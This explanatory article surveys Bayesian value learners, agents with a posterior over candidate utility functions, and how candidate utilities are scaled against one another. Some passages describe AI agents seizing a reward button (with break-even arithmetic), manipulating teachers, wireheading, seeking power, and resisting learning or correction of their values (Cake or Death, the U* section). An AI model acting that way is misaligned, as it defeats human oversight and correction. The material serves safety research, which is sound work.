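# Bayesian agents with a posterior over candidate utility functions

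## Agents that do not know their own utility function

A Bayesian agent with a posterior over candidate utility functions is a mathematical model of a decision maker that starts out uncertain about its own goal. Its designers supply a set of possible goals, a probability for each, and a rule for revising those probabilities as the agent observes more. AI safety researchers adopted the design because nobody knows how to specify completely and correctly what people would want a very capable machine to do. Economists and decision analysts had been working on much the same idea since the 1970s because people often don't know their own preferences.

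### Histories, utilities and Bayes' rule

Formal work on such agents starts from a repeating cycle in which the agent takes an action and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation. The interaction history, written h, is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), each action and each observation can depend on all of h, so the first observation can still affect the thousandth action.

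A utility function U assigns a number to each complete history or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. An agent is rarely certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the standard rule is to take the action with the highest one. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. For example, a sure 0.6 is better than an even chance of 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55, but worse than an even chance of 1 or 0.3, which averages 0.65.

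Houlding's doctoral thesis in mathematics, *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008), gives the example of a shopper who is uncertain about her own utilities. She is choosing fruit for lunch, and has eaten plenty of apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it before paying.

Suppose a shopper is choosing between an apple, which is worth 0.6 to her, and a banana, whose value to her is uncertain. She has two candidate utility functions. Under one she loves bananas and this one is worth 1, and under the other she finds them mealy and it is worth 0.1. She has no evidence favoring either candidate, so her utility prior gives each a probability of one half. The banana's expected utility is therefore 0.55, which is less than 0.6, so she should buy the apple.

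Then a friend tells her that he loves bananas. How much this should move her depends on how she thinks his taste relates to hers. Say she puts the chance of hearing such a remark at 80% if she is a banana lover herself and at 40% if she isn't. These two figures are the utility likelihood, the probability of the observation under each candidate. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

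P(U | observation) = P(observation | U) × P(U) / (sum of the same product over all candidates)

The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so her posterior is two thirds that she loves bananas and one third that she does not. The banana's expected utility rises to 0.70, and she should now buy it. If she had thought his taste was unrelated to hers, the two likelihoods would have been equal, the posterior would have stayed at one half, and she would have bought the apple.

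For a single purchase, as Houlding points out, she acts exactly as she would if her averaged utilities were her real ones. A sequence of purchases is different because an early one can teach her what she likes. Suppose she hasn't heard the friend's remark and is planning two lunches. Two apples are worth 1.2. A banana on the first day is worth 0.55 on average, but eating it settles which candidate is right, so on the second day she gets either another banana worth 1 or an apple worth 0.6, an average of 0.8. Starting with the banana is therefore worth 1.35 in total, but a shopper who mistook the averages for her real utilities would never try it.

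### AIXI and the reward signal

AIXI, the best-known idealized agent in AI theory, knows its own utility function. In Hutter's 2000 design, it receives a number called the reward with each observation, and its utility is the sum of those rewards over its lifetime. It starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it considers every computable environment ν and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. Simpler environments therefore get exponentially more weight. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under this prior. No computer can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as an upper bound, meaning that no agent can earn more expected reward when averaged over all computable environments and tasks with that weighting.

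Hutter observes that, except in special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance, and he offers AIXI as a solution to both problems. Humans are part of the agent's environment and communicate the goal by giving rewards, so they dictate what is good. AIXI is therefore uncertain about many things, including which actions will earn reward, but its definition fixes reward as the quantity to maximize.

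Dewey (2011) criticized this step in *Learning What to Value*, a paper for that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. A reward is a number that arrives on a channel. The designers mean it to stand for something, such as a clean room or a cured patient, but the agent ranks possible futures by the numbers alone. In some of these futures, a capable agent can secure the channel and receive the maximum reward at every step. The agent ranks those futures above the ones in which it does the work and waits for people to reward it.

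Whether the agent gains by this depends on the rewards and the chance of success. For example, a cleaning robot might run for 1,000 cycles and earn 1 for every cycle in which its supervisor finds the room clean. Cleaning succeeds 70% of the time, for an expected total of 700. If the robot is certain to succeed in taking over the supervisor's reward button, and needs 100 cycles to do it, it can then hold the button down and collect 900. If the takeover has only a 50% chance of working, and the supervisor switches the robot off when it fails, the expected total is 450, so cleaning is better. The break-even chance is about 78%. A weak reward maximizer may therefore behave well for years and stop once a takeover is likely enough to succeed, which is a bad property for a design meant for very capable machines.

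Hutter anticipated part of this problem in 2003, when he wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward, and that AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly if no manipulable humans stood in the way. He expected AIXI not to hack its feedback, because tampering was unlikely to help its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. This argument covers only cases in which tampering shortens the agent's life. An agent that could seize the reward channel and also protect itself would have no such reason to hold back. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) are more pessimistic in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose to administer.

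Dewey's argument applies to agents that maximize reward by definition. A system trained with rewards may learn a different decision rule, in which case the conclusion doesn't automatically apply.

### From one fixed function to a pool

Dewey's first repair is to specify the goal in the agent's utility function instead of sending it through the reward channel. An observation-utility maximizer has a single utility function over complete histories, which its designers build in, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. It may still receive a reward signal, but only as one more observation. The designers can assign low utility to any history in which the robot breaks into the control room and holds down the button, provided that the break-in leaves a trace in the history. AIXI is the special case in which the utility function adds up the rewards.

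The drawback is that the designers must write the utility function in full before switching the agent on. With two possible actions, two possible observations and 20 cycles, there are more than a trillion complete histories. That is too many to list, so in practice the designers write a formula. If the formula wrongly rates a history highly, the agent has reason to bring that history about.

Wyeth and Hutter work out this generalization of AIXI rigorously for continuous utility functions. Some hypotheses in AIXI's mixture predict observations up to a point and then predict nothing. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In one of their examples, the agent can take action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which ends the history with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). If a history that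 ends earns nothing further, always taking action 1 has value 1 and always taking action 2 has value 2/3. Another common treatment is to ignore the missing probability and rescale the rest, which raises the value of always taking action 2 to 2. The best policy therefore depends on how the utility function values histories that end, which a designer could easily overlook.

Dewey's own proposal was the value learner, an agent with a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability P(U|h) for each, which changes with the history h. The agent maximizes expected utility averaged over the pool. Dewey presented value learners as able to learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, so long as the designers provide an idea of what constitutes evidence about it. The designers no longer write down the goal, but they must still specify the pool, the prior, and what each observation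 would imply about the goal. An error in any of these can make the agent pursue the wrong goal, just as an error in a fixed utility function can.

### The adviser and the client

Most of these elements predate Dewey's paper. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot had been developing an alternative to standard decision theory since 1974. In *Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987), they objected that the standard theory accounts for new information changing a person's probabilities but not their utilities. In their model, a person compares the satisfaction they expected from a consequence with what they got, and revises their expected utilities by Bayes' rule. Herbert Simon had made the underlying point in 1955, when he observed that people can't tell how much they like cheese before they have eaten some.

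There is modest evidence that people behave this way. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. A model in which buyers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy whichever brand looks best at the moment.

Cyert and DeGroot thought that learning about one's own utilities could explain both the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices that no fixed utility function fits, and the coming and going of fashions. Houlding accepts neither explanation, because the first would require people to learn their own preferences merely from being offered two lotteries, and because fashions more probably reflect real changes in taste. The second objection matters for machines too. Bayesian updating over a fixed set of candidate utility functions suits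 an agent that is discovering a goal that stays the same. If the goal changes, the agent needs a model of how it changes, or old evidence will mislead it.

Around 2000, a group of computer scientists studied an adviser who is uncertain about another person's utility function, rather than a person uncertain about their own. Their test case was whether and how to test a fetus for abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both available tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more than amniocentesis does, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. The right choice depends on how a particular woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, but doctors had been recommending testing to every woman over 35 regardless of these preferences.

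Asking each patient for her full utility function was impractical. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) counted 108 distinct outcomes in this decision, or 66 after simplification. Interviewers could assess about ten an hour, and practitioners warned that answers became much less consistent after the first few questions. Chajewska and Koller proposed treating a person's utility for each outcome as a random variable and estimating its distribution from a database of other people's partly recorded utility functions. They assumed that the population divides into several groups whose members have similar utilities. The adviser can then start with a prior informed by data when advising a new patient.

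Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, turned this into a working procedure. The program finds the best strategy for its current distribution over the patient's utilities. It then estimates how much she would lose, on average, by following that strategy instead of the one that is truly best for her. If the expected loss is small enough, the program recommends the strategy. Otherwise it asks her another question. Each question offers a choice between a given outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, so if she prefers the certain outcome, its utility is above p. The program then deletes the part of its distribution where that utility is below p, rescales the rest and repeats the process.

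This update treats every answer as infallible, although the same researchers stress how unreliable such answers are. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) added a response model, Pr(r|q,u), the probability that a user with true utility function u gives response r to question q. The simplest version has one fixed rate for mistaken yeses and another for mistaken noes. Suppose an outcome's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the user says it is above 0.5. Its expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the answer is infallible, but only to 0.70 if the error rate is 10% in each direction.

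Boutilier's system has the main components of a value learner: a distribution over utility functions, a likelihood, Bayes' rule, and decisions by expected utility averaged over the functions that remain possible. But its problem is much easier. The client has a utility function and answers questions about it. In Boutilier's model, the questions never alter that function and the final decision ends the process, so the system cannot change what it is trying to learn. An agent that acts in the open world for a long time gets camera images, passing remarks and incomplete instructions instead of answers to questions about well-formed gambles. It has no database of the goals that designers have had in mind for similar machines, and its own actions help to determine what it observes next.

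That comparison raises three questions. What links an observation to a utility function, so that the observation should change the function's probability? Where does the prior come from when there is no population of earlier clients to sample? After any amount of evidence, does the posterior settle on the utility function the designers meant, or on another that fits the evidence equally well?

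## How the agent chooses an action

A value learner maximizes expected utility, as agents with fixed goals do, but the weights on its candidate utility functions depend on the future it is considering. Dewey wrote the rule for an agent with a finite life. Let h be the interaction history so far, a an action the agent could take next, and h′ a complete history that starts with h and a and runs to the end of the agent's life. The agent takes the action for which this sum is largest:

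V(a) = Σ_h′ P1(h′ | h, a) × [ Σ_U U(h′) × P2(U | h′) ]

The sum in brackets is the value of one possible future, h′, averaged over the candidate utility functions. P2(U | h′) is the probability that U is the correct one, given everything that happens in h′. The outer sum weights each future by P1(h′ | h, a), the probability that it occurs if the agent does a now.

Since h′ includes the agent's own later actions, P1 has to predict those too. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) instead scores a whole policy, a plan for every possible history. The two sums are otherwise the same.

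P2 depends on h′, which contains evidence the agent hasn't seen yet. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* shows why this matters with a sandwich-delivery drone. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can find out which at a small loss of utility. Say that delivery to the right place is worth 1 and finding out loses 0.05. If the drone uses its present weights, delivery to either place is worth 0.5 whether or not it finds out, so finding out only loses 0.05. If it uses the weights it will have afterwards, an informed delivery is worth 1, so finding out first is worth 0.95 and guessing is worth 0.5.

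### Separate models for facts and goals

P1 covers what will happen, and P2 covers which utility function is correct. The designers specify them separately. P1 can start out poor and improve, because each new observation either fits its predictions or doesn't, but nothing comparable corrects P2. For example, two household robots could have the same P1 and both expect their owner to sigh when they start vacuuming. Under one robot's P2, a sigh is evidence against vacuuming, while under the other's it is a sign of relief. Both robots could predict every sigh correctly for years and still disagree about whether to vacuum.

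*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that infers its utility function from rewards. The agent uses one distribution, B, to predict states and rewards, and another, C, over candidate utility functions. C also implies reward predictions, because each candidate assigns a definite reward to each state, and these predictions can contradict B's. Suppose a chess-playing agent has no idea which positions are wins, and there are three possible rewards. The chance of the top reward is then one third under C. If the agent has rewired its sensor to report the top reward every time, the chance is 100% under B. Everitt and Hutter require B and C to agree whenever the sensor works properly, and they allow the agent only actions after which the two still agree. They leave open how to construct a suitable pair in general.

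### Possible worlds instead of histories

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses a version of the rule that sums over possible worlds w:

V(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

Here e is the evidence so far, and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function. "Correct" means only that the agent's program treats u as correct, so the rule applies whether or not there are moral facts. The probability of C(u) can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even in a fully described world, so an agent might collect every relevant fact and still be unsure of its goal.

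Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a rule with the same structure. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 21* summarizes it, the agent has a prior over possible worlds and, for each world, a distribution over which values are correct there. The designers choose the criterion of correctness. One suggested criterion is that the correct values are those a particular simulated person would report having after being given a great deal of computing power. The agent doesn't know at first which values meet the criterion, but it can investigate.

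Armstrong faults Dewey's version for not distinguishing worlds that differ but look the same to the agent. In a variation on the sandwich delivery, the drone hands the sandwich to a courier who knows where the customer is, and the drone never hears anything more. The customer and the sandwich both end up at home in half of the possible worlds and at work in the other half. Armstrong's rule scores each world by the goal that is correct in it, so using the courier is worth 1.

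Dewey's rule uses only one history, which ends with the handover. The home-delivery function might score that history at 0.5, the chance that the sandwich goes to the customer's home, and the work-delivery function might do the same. The courier is then worth 0.5, no better than a guess. Designers who notice this problem can fix it by making each candidate function score the history as if that function were the correct one.

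All three versions average over the candidates instead of acting on the most likely one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 21* objects that averaging can produce a mixture of behaviors that serves no goal well, and thinks that children who copy an adult assume the most likely goal. But acting on the most likely goal ignores how good or bad the action would be under the others. Suppose a machine is 60% sure that its owner wants an old shed gone, which would make demolishing it worth 1, and 40% sure that she treasures it, which would make demolition worth −10. The average is −3.4, so a value learner leaves the shed alone, while a machine that acted on the most likely goal would demolish it.

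### Cake or Death

Armstrong devised a small test case to show how a slight change in the rule can make an agent refuse to learn. It first appeared in a blog post, *Cake, or death!*, and is named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent has two candidate utility functions, each with probability one half. One assigns a utility of 1 to each cake the agent bakes, and the other assigns 1 to each death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is correct. Asking doesn't reduce its utility, and the answer removes all uncertainty about which function is correct.

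If the agent doesn't ask, a cake has expected utility 0.5 and three deaths have expected utility 1.5, so it causes three deaths. If it asks, it can predict that it will act on the programmer's answer. This leaves open how it should value those later acts.

| What happens | What the agent then does | Value by its present weights | Value by the weights it will then have |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks and hears "cake" | Bakes one cake | 0.5 | 1 |
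| It asks and hears "death" | Causes three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |
| It doesn't ask | Causes three deaths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two answers are equally likely. If the agent uses its present weights, asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it uses the weights it will have after hearing the answer, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it asks.

The mistake is to replace P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a) in the formula. The agent doesn't know which answer it will get, so P(C(u) | e, a) equals one half whether it asks or not. Armstrong calls the result the naive Cake or Death problem and defines it as using today's values to judge the actions of a future self whose values will be different. An agent with this flaw will generally resist changes to its values. The error is obvious in such a small example, but Armstrong reports that the faulty formula was a common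 way of writing the rule.

A learning agent will try to avoid learning if it maximizes its current average utility at every step and recalculates the average as evidence comes in. Everitt and Hutter point out that such an agent has a different goal at each step, and it can better achieve its current goal if its future selves share that goal. In the extreme case, it would remove its own ability to learn. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by scoring each outcome with the posterior the agent will have after seeing the resulting evidence.

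*Value learners & wireheading* argues that looking only a limited number of steps ahead causes similar trouble. It compares such an agent to a hedonist who always cares only about the next three years. He takes out a loan that falls due after that and spends it on pleasure. But in two years he will care about the repayment and start to worry, which would spoil part of the period he cares about now. His best plan therefore includes preventing his future self from worrying. Similarly, an agent that plans ten steps ahead would want its next self to plan only nine. Dewey's rule avoids this because the agent always plans to the same final moment, but a practical agent can rarely plan that far. The argument is informal and assumes that the agent can modify or constrain its future self.

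*Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* (Armstrong, 2017) distinguishes the distribution over reward functions that the learning process assigns to a complete history from the agent's estimate, partway through, of what that final distribution will be. The definition of a policy's value uses the final distribution, and the running estimate is a practical tool for calculating that value. Some learning processes have no such estimate built in. The decision rule only needs a weight for each candidate reward function at the end of each history, and those weights don't have to come from Bayes' rule.

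The correct rule makes the agent ask, but the agent will still cause three deaths if the programmer says "death". The rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will always ask. If the weights are badly designed, an agent that can predict the answer may still prefer not to hear it.

### When no more evidence can arrive

Suppose that nothing the agent could observe from now on would change its weights. Then P2(U | h′) has the same value in every future the agent could reach. Call that value p_U. The rule becomes

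V(a) = Σ_h′ P1(h′ | h, a) × Ū(h′), where Ū(h′) = Σ_U p_U × U(h′)

Ū is the probability-weighted average of the candidate utility functions. Because the probabilities p_U no longer vary, Ū is an ordinary utility function, and V(a) is its expected value. The agent therefore makes the same choices as one that is certain its goal is Ū.

The action with the highest average utility can be one that isn't best under any candidate utility function. Suppose a heating system assigns equal probability to its owner's ideal temperature being 18°C or 24°C, and each candidate's utility is the negative of the squared difference between the room's temperature and that candidate's ideal. The average utility is highest at 21°C. If the system can't learn anything more about the owner's preference, it will hold the room at 21°C, just as it would if she had asked for that temperature.

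Yudkowsky concludes in *Moral uncertainty* that uncertainty about utility only works as uncertainty if some conceivable observation could resolve it. In his example, a fair quantum coin determines which of two utility functions is correct for an agent. The coin lands inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy it. If the agent can't find out how the coin landed, it behaves as if it were certain of a half-and-half mixture of the two functions. In the version with possible worlds, this also requires that the results of the agent's actions don't depend on which function is correct. The drone's courier breaks that condition because he takes the sandwich wherever the correct goal requires.

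The blog post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* argues that an agent can expect to learn nothing more about its goal, however uncertain it is. Many people expect an uncertain agent to act cautiously until it knows more, but the post argues that this intuition is about how much the agent expects to learn. The post measures learning by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later posterior from the present one, which is roughly how badly the agent's present beliefs would approximate its later ones.

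In Cake or Death, the agent gives two candidate utility functions equal probability, so it starts with one bit of uncertainty. If it can ask which one is correct, it expects to gain one bit of information. If the programmer is unreachable and nobody else knows the answer, it expects to gain none and immediately causes three deaths, though its uncertainty is the same. Averaging over the candidates can still make an agent cautious when it has no prospect of learning, as in the shed example, but a fixed utility function with a large penalty for demolition would have the same effect.

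An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can also learn only a limited amount about its goal. The information it can expect to gain over its whole life is at most its initial uncertainty, which is one bit for two equally likely candidates. Once it has learned all it can, it acts on a fixed average of the candidate utility functions, whether or not that average is close to what the designers wanted.

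### One fixed function of complete histories

Even while evidence is still coming in, a value learner is equivalent to an agent with a single utility function. Define

U*(h′) = Σ_U U(h′) × P2(U | h′)

U*(h′) is the bracketed sum in Dewey's rule, so the rule becomes V(a) = Σ_h′ P1(h′ | h, a) × U*(h′). The designers fixed the pool of candidate utility functions and P2 at the start, and a complete history contains all the evidence the agent will ever get, so U* assigns one definite number to each history. Someone could in principle calculate all these numbers before switching the agent on. The agent therefore maximizes the expected value of one unchanging function. Armstrong and colleagues define this function in their own setting and use it to restate the value of a policy.

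For Cake or Death, U* consists of six numbers. If the agent asks, hears "cake" and bakes one, the history has the value 1. If it asks, hears "death" and causes three deaths, the value is 3. The two histories in which it asks and then does the opposite of what it heard have the value 0. If it doesn't ask, baking a cake has the value 0.5 and causing three deaths has the value 1.5. An agent that used these six numbers without any candidate utility functions would make the same choices, including asking first.

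Formally, value learners are a kind of observation-utility maximizer, the fixed-goal design that Dewey proposed first. U* also belongs to the class of utility functions to which Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI, because any function of histories of a fixed finite length is continuous in their sense. Conversely, an agent with a fixed utility function is a value learner with only one candidate. No test of behavior could therefore show that an agent has a pool of candidates rather than a single complicated goal.

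Calling a value learner "uncertain" is still partly a description of the shape of U*. U* gives different scores to a cake baked before a conversation with the programmer and one baked after it, whereas a function that simply counted cakes would score them the same. The scores differ because the conversation is evidence, which is also why the agent wants to have it. Yudkowsky calls such a function a meta-utility function and gives the example of an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he did not. He writes that the agent will be motivated to look into the history, but this requires that the answer could change its choice. If the only alternative to cake is worth nothing, the agent eats the cake either way and gains nothing from learning the facts. If there is also a pie worth 9 in both cases, and the agent thinks the two accounts equally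 likely, then learning the truth first raises its expected utility from 9 to 9.5.

The agent can also be uncertain in a stronger sense. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* describes this as a game in which someone draws a utility function from the pool according to the prior and scores the agent by it. If P2 is the Bayesian posterior about which function was drawn, and P1 comes from the same probability model, then U*(h′) is the agent's best estimate of its true score after seeing all of h′. Averaging these estimates over possible futures gives the expected true score, so maximizing U* is the best the agent can do, by its own beliefs, when it doesn't know its goal.

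But U* exists for any P2, including one that raises a candidate's probability whenever the agent performs a particular action. In that case there may be no hidden fact for the agent to discover. Armstrong and colleagues note that we can't tell from U* alone whether the agent can push the learning process toward an easier goal. That depends on the pool of candidates, P2 and the agent's beliefs about its environment.

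The design's practical advantage is that a pool and a rule of evidence may be much easier to write down than U* itself. Armstrong adds that the agent doesn't have to store the candidates separately, provided it can estimate their weighted sum. The drawback is that the agent has no doubts about U*. Suppose the designers discover that P2 treats sighs of annoyance as signs of relief, and they want to correct it. The correction would replace U* with a different function, and an agent that maximizes U* will usually expect to do worse by U* if it accepts the change. It therefore has the same reason to resist as an agent with a single fixed goal.

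## Putting candidate utility functions on one scale

Averaging over candidate utility functions requires a common scale as well as a probability for each candidate. Preferences determine a utility function only up to a choice of zero point and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to all of a function's values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change how it ranks options and gambles. When the agent averages over several candidates, multiplying one candidate's values by a positive number can change the agent's choice. Adding a constant to them doesn't, provided the agent's actions can't change that candidate's expected probability.

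Suppose U1 has probability 0.9 and assigns 1 to act a and 0 to act b, while U2 has probability 0.1 and assigns 0 to a and 1 to b. Act a has an expected utility of 0.9 and b has 0.1, so the agent picks a. Multiplying U2 by 10 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it raises the expected utility of b to 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent picks b.

A program can always compute an average because its designers have already written each candidate as particular numbers. They may not have noticed that these numbers were a choice. In Cake or Death, the uninformed agent caused three deaths because a cake under one candidate counted for as much as a death under the other. If a cake had counted for four times as much as a death, the agent would have baked a cake instead.

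### Scale and probability

Write p_i for the probability of candidate i, and k_i for the factor by which the designers have multiplied it. Before any evidence arrives, the expected utility of an action is

V(a) = Σ_i p_i × k_i × U_i(a)

Probability and scale affect the choice only through their product, p_i × k_i. In the example, the products are 0.9 and 1. An agent that kept the original U2 but gave it a probability of 53% would have products in the same ratio, so it would make the same choices. Nobody could tell from those choices whether the agent thinks U2 is likely or treats it as important.

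Evidence changes the probabilities but not the scales. If U2's scale is ten times too large, the agent needs evidence ten times as likely under U1 as under U2 to cancel the error. The scale stops mattering once a single candidate has practically all the probability, but the agent may have to make many decisions before then.

### Reference outcomes

Preferences don't determine how good b is if U2 is correct, compared with how good a is if U1 is correct. Boutilier (2003) calls the average over utility functions "expected expected utility". He warns that decisions based on this average depend on how each function is represented, and uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when such decisions are sensible.

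Two outcomes, one better than the other, are enough to put the candidates on one scale if each outcome has the same value under every candidate. They work like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, because rescaling any one candidate would break the agreement. Medical decision analysts usually choose the best and worst possible outcomes, as was done in the prenatal-testing program. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) explains that they commonly include the patient's own death among the outcomes, on the presumption that it is equally bad for everyone. A patient's choices between gambles can't test this presumption, because they show only how her own outcomes compare with one another.

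The choice of reference outcomes can decide which option the agent prefers. For example, a household robot might have to weigh an hour of its owner's time against an hour of her dog's comfort. Under one candidate, the dog's hour is worth two of hers. Under the other, it is worth a hundredth of hers, and the two candidates are equally likely. If the designers set the owner's hour at 1 under both candidates, the dog's hour averages 1.005, so the dog narrowly comes first. If they set the dog's hour at 1 instead, the owner's hour averages 50.25, so the owner comes first by a wide margin.

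The same choice can go unnoticed when it is part of a technical convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses utility functions that are weighted sums of an outcome's features. It fixes the scale either by making the weights add up to 1 or by giving the vector of weights a length of 1. The two conventions are equivalent for representing a single person's preferences, but not for averaging candidate utility functions. If one candidate puts all its weight on the first feature and another, equally likely, weights two features equally, the average weights are 0.75 and 0.25 under the first convention and about 0.85 and 0.35 under the second. An agent choosing between one unit of the first feature and 2.7 units of the second would take the one unit under the first convention and the 2.7 units under the second.

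### Equal range and equal variance

Without trustworthy reference outcomes, designers can rescale each candidate by a statistic of its own values. Philosophers have studied such methods for moral uncertainty, where the candidates are moral theories. Equal range sets the best option at 1 and the worst at 0:

Û(x) = (U(x) − min U) / (max U − min U)

Equal variance sets the mean at 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, at 1:

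Û(x) = (U(x) − mean U) / (standard deviation of U)

Either method undoes the tenfold multiplication of U2, and the agent picks a again.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, reject equal range because of cases like this one. Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save the five people in her family. If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, saving them covers 5 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range, while the lie covers the whole absolutist range. Under equal range, Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if she gave absolutism a probability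 of only one in 100 million.

Equalizing variance reduces this advantage because variance depends on all the values, not only the two extremes. A theory that puts half of all options at 0 and half at 1 has a range of two standard deviations. A theory that puts 98% of options at 0, 1% at 10 and 1% at −10 has a range of about 14 standard deviations. After rescaling, the second theory's range is about seven times as wide as the first's.

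Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal variance as the best way to give equally probable theories equal influence. In their argument, each theory is a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to the options. A theory that rates all options the same has no influence on the choice, and any theory's standard deviation is proportional to its distance from the nearest such theory. Equal variance therefore puts every theory equally far from having no influence. The argument depends on using straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning leads to equal range.

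They also discuss the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that more is at stake under some theories than others. This objection is especially strong when a machine is learning what one person wants. Say a cleaning robot is 60% sure that its owner slightly prefers lavender spray to unscented, and 40% sure that she is dangerously allergic to lavender. If the robot gives the two candidate utility functions the same range in this decision, it sprays lavender.

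Designers can reduce this problem by scaling each candidate over all the decisions the agent might face, so that some decisions can have higher stakes than others. This also prevents cyclic preferences. For example, three equally likely candidates might rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. If the agent rescales for each pair of options, two candidates always outweigh one, so it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. But to scale over all decisions, designers need a probability distribution over every option the agent might ever have, and the scale depends on that distribution.

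Rescaling for each decision can also leave the agent worse off under every candidate. Suppose the same agent is offered three deals in turn, each worth +1 under two candidates and −10 under the third, with the −10 falling under a different candidate each time. It accepts all three and ends up 8 worse off whichever candidate is correct. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many rules that avoid comparing values across theories, including variance normalization, can recommend sequences of choices that are worse according to every theory.

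### Scaling by what the agent can do

Armstrong worked on these methods with the same three philosophers. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he applies them to policies by taking the expected utility of every policy available to the agent under each candidate and rescaling those numbers. The method he finds most appealing sets the gap in expected utility between the average policy and the best one to 1, because he sees an agent's job as moving the world from what random behavior would produce to the best it can achieve. A follow-up post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, adds that this gap is also how much utility an agent that knew nothing about its utility function would give up to learn it, since it would otherwise have to act at random.

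Rescaling utility functions so that they all have the same gap between the best policy and the average policy treats a function and its opposite differently. If one of four policies is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the gap is 0.75. If one is worth −1 and the others are worth 0, the gap is 0.25, so rescaling multiplies the second function by a factor three times as large.

A stranger defect of equal variance is that duplicating one option can change the choice between the others. Suppose an assistant can do a, do b or send a letter. U1 has probability 0.54 and assigns these options utilities of 1, 0 and 0. U2 has probability 0.46 and assigns them 0, 1 and 0.5. Under equal variance the assistant does a. If it can send the letter in either black or blue ink, which makes no difference under either candidate, the extra option changes both standard deviations and the assistant does b instead.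 Of the five methods that Armstrong compares, only equal range passes all his tests of this kind, though he finds it hard to see why the worst possible policy should matter.

None of the five passes a stricter test, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option the agent doesn't choose never changes its choice among the others. A change in the agent's abilities can therefore change its priorities. If a robot gets a tool that lets it achieve ten times as much under U2, equal range divides U2 by ten. The robot then gives U2 a tenth of its former weight, even in decisions where the tool is useless.

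A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests scaling the candidates so that one dollar is worth the same under each. This gives odd results for a candidate under which money hardly matters, because scaling up the value of a dollar also scales up the value of everything else. The commenter still considers the approach sane for learning a person's values, though not for moral uncertainty. That seems reasonable, since money has some value under most plausible accounts of what a person wants.

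### Voting among candidates

Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) tests voting rules on small simulated agents facing versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it toward one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Diverting the trolley therefore scores −1 under both theories, and doing nothing scores −X under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one. If both theories are equally probable, averaging their scores favors diverting once X exceeds 2. If the designers write the deontological penalty as −10 instead of −1, the theory's preferences stay the same, but X has to exceed 11.

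In their first scheme, Nash voting, a separate learning system represents each theory and uses a fixed budget to vote for or against actions. The agent weights the votes by the theories' probabilities and takes the action with the highest total. In a single trolley problem, each system used its whole budget on its favorite action, so the agent followed the more probable theory however many people were on the track. In a version with a compromise option that was second best under both theories for large X, the agent essentially never chose it.

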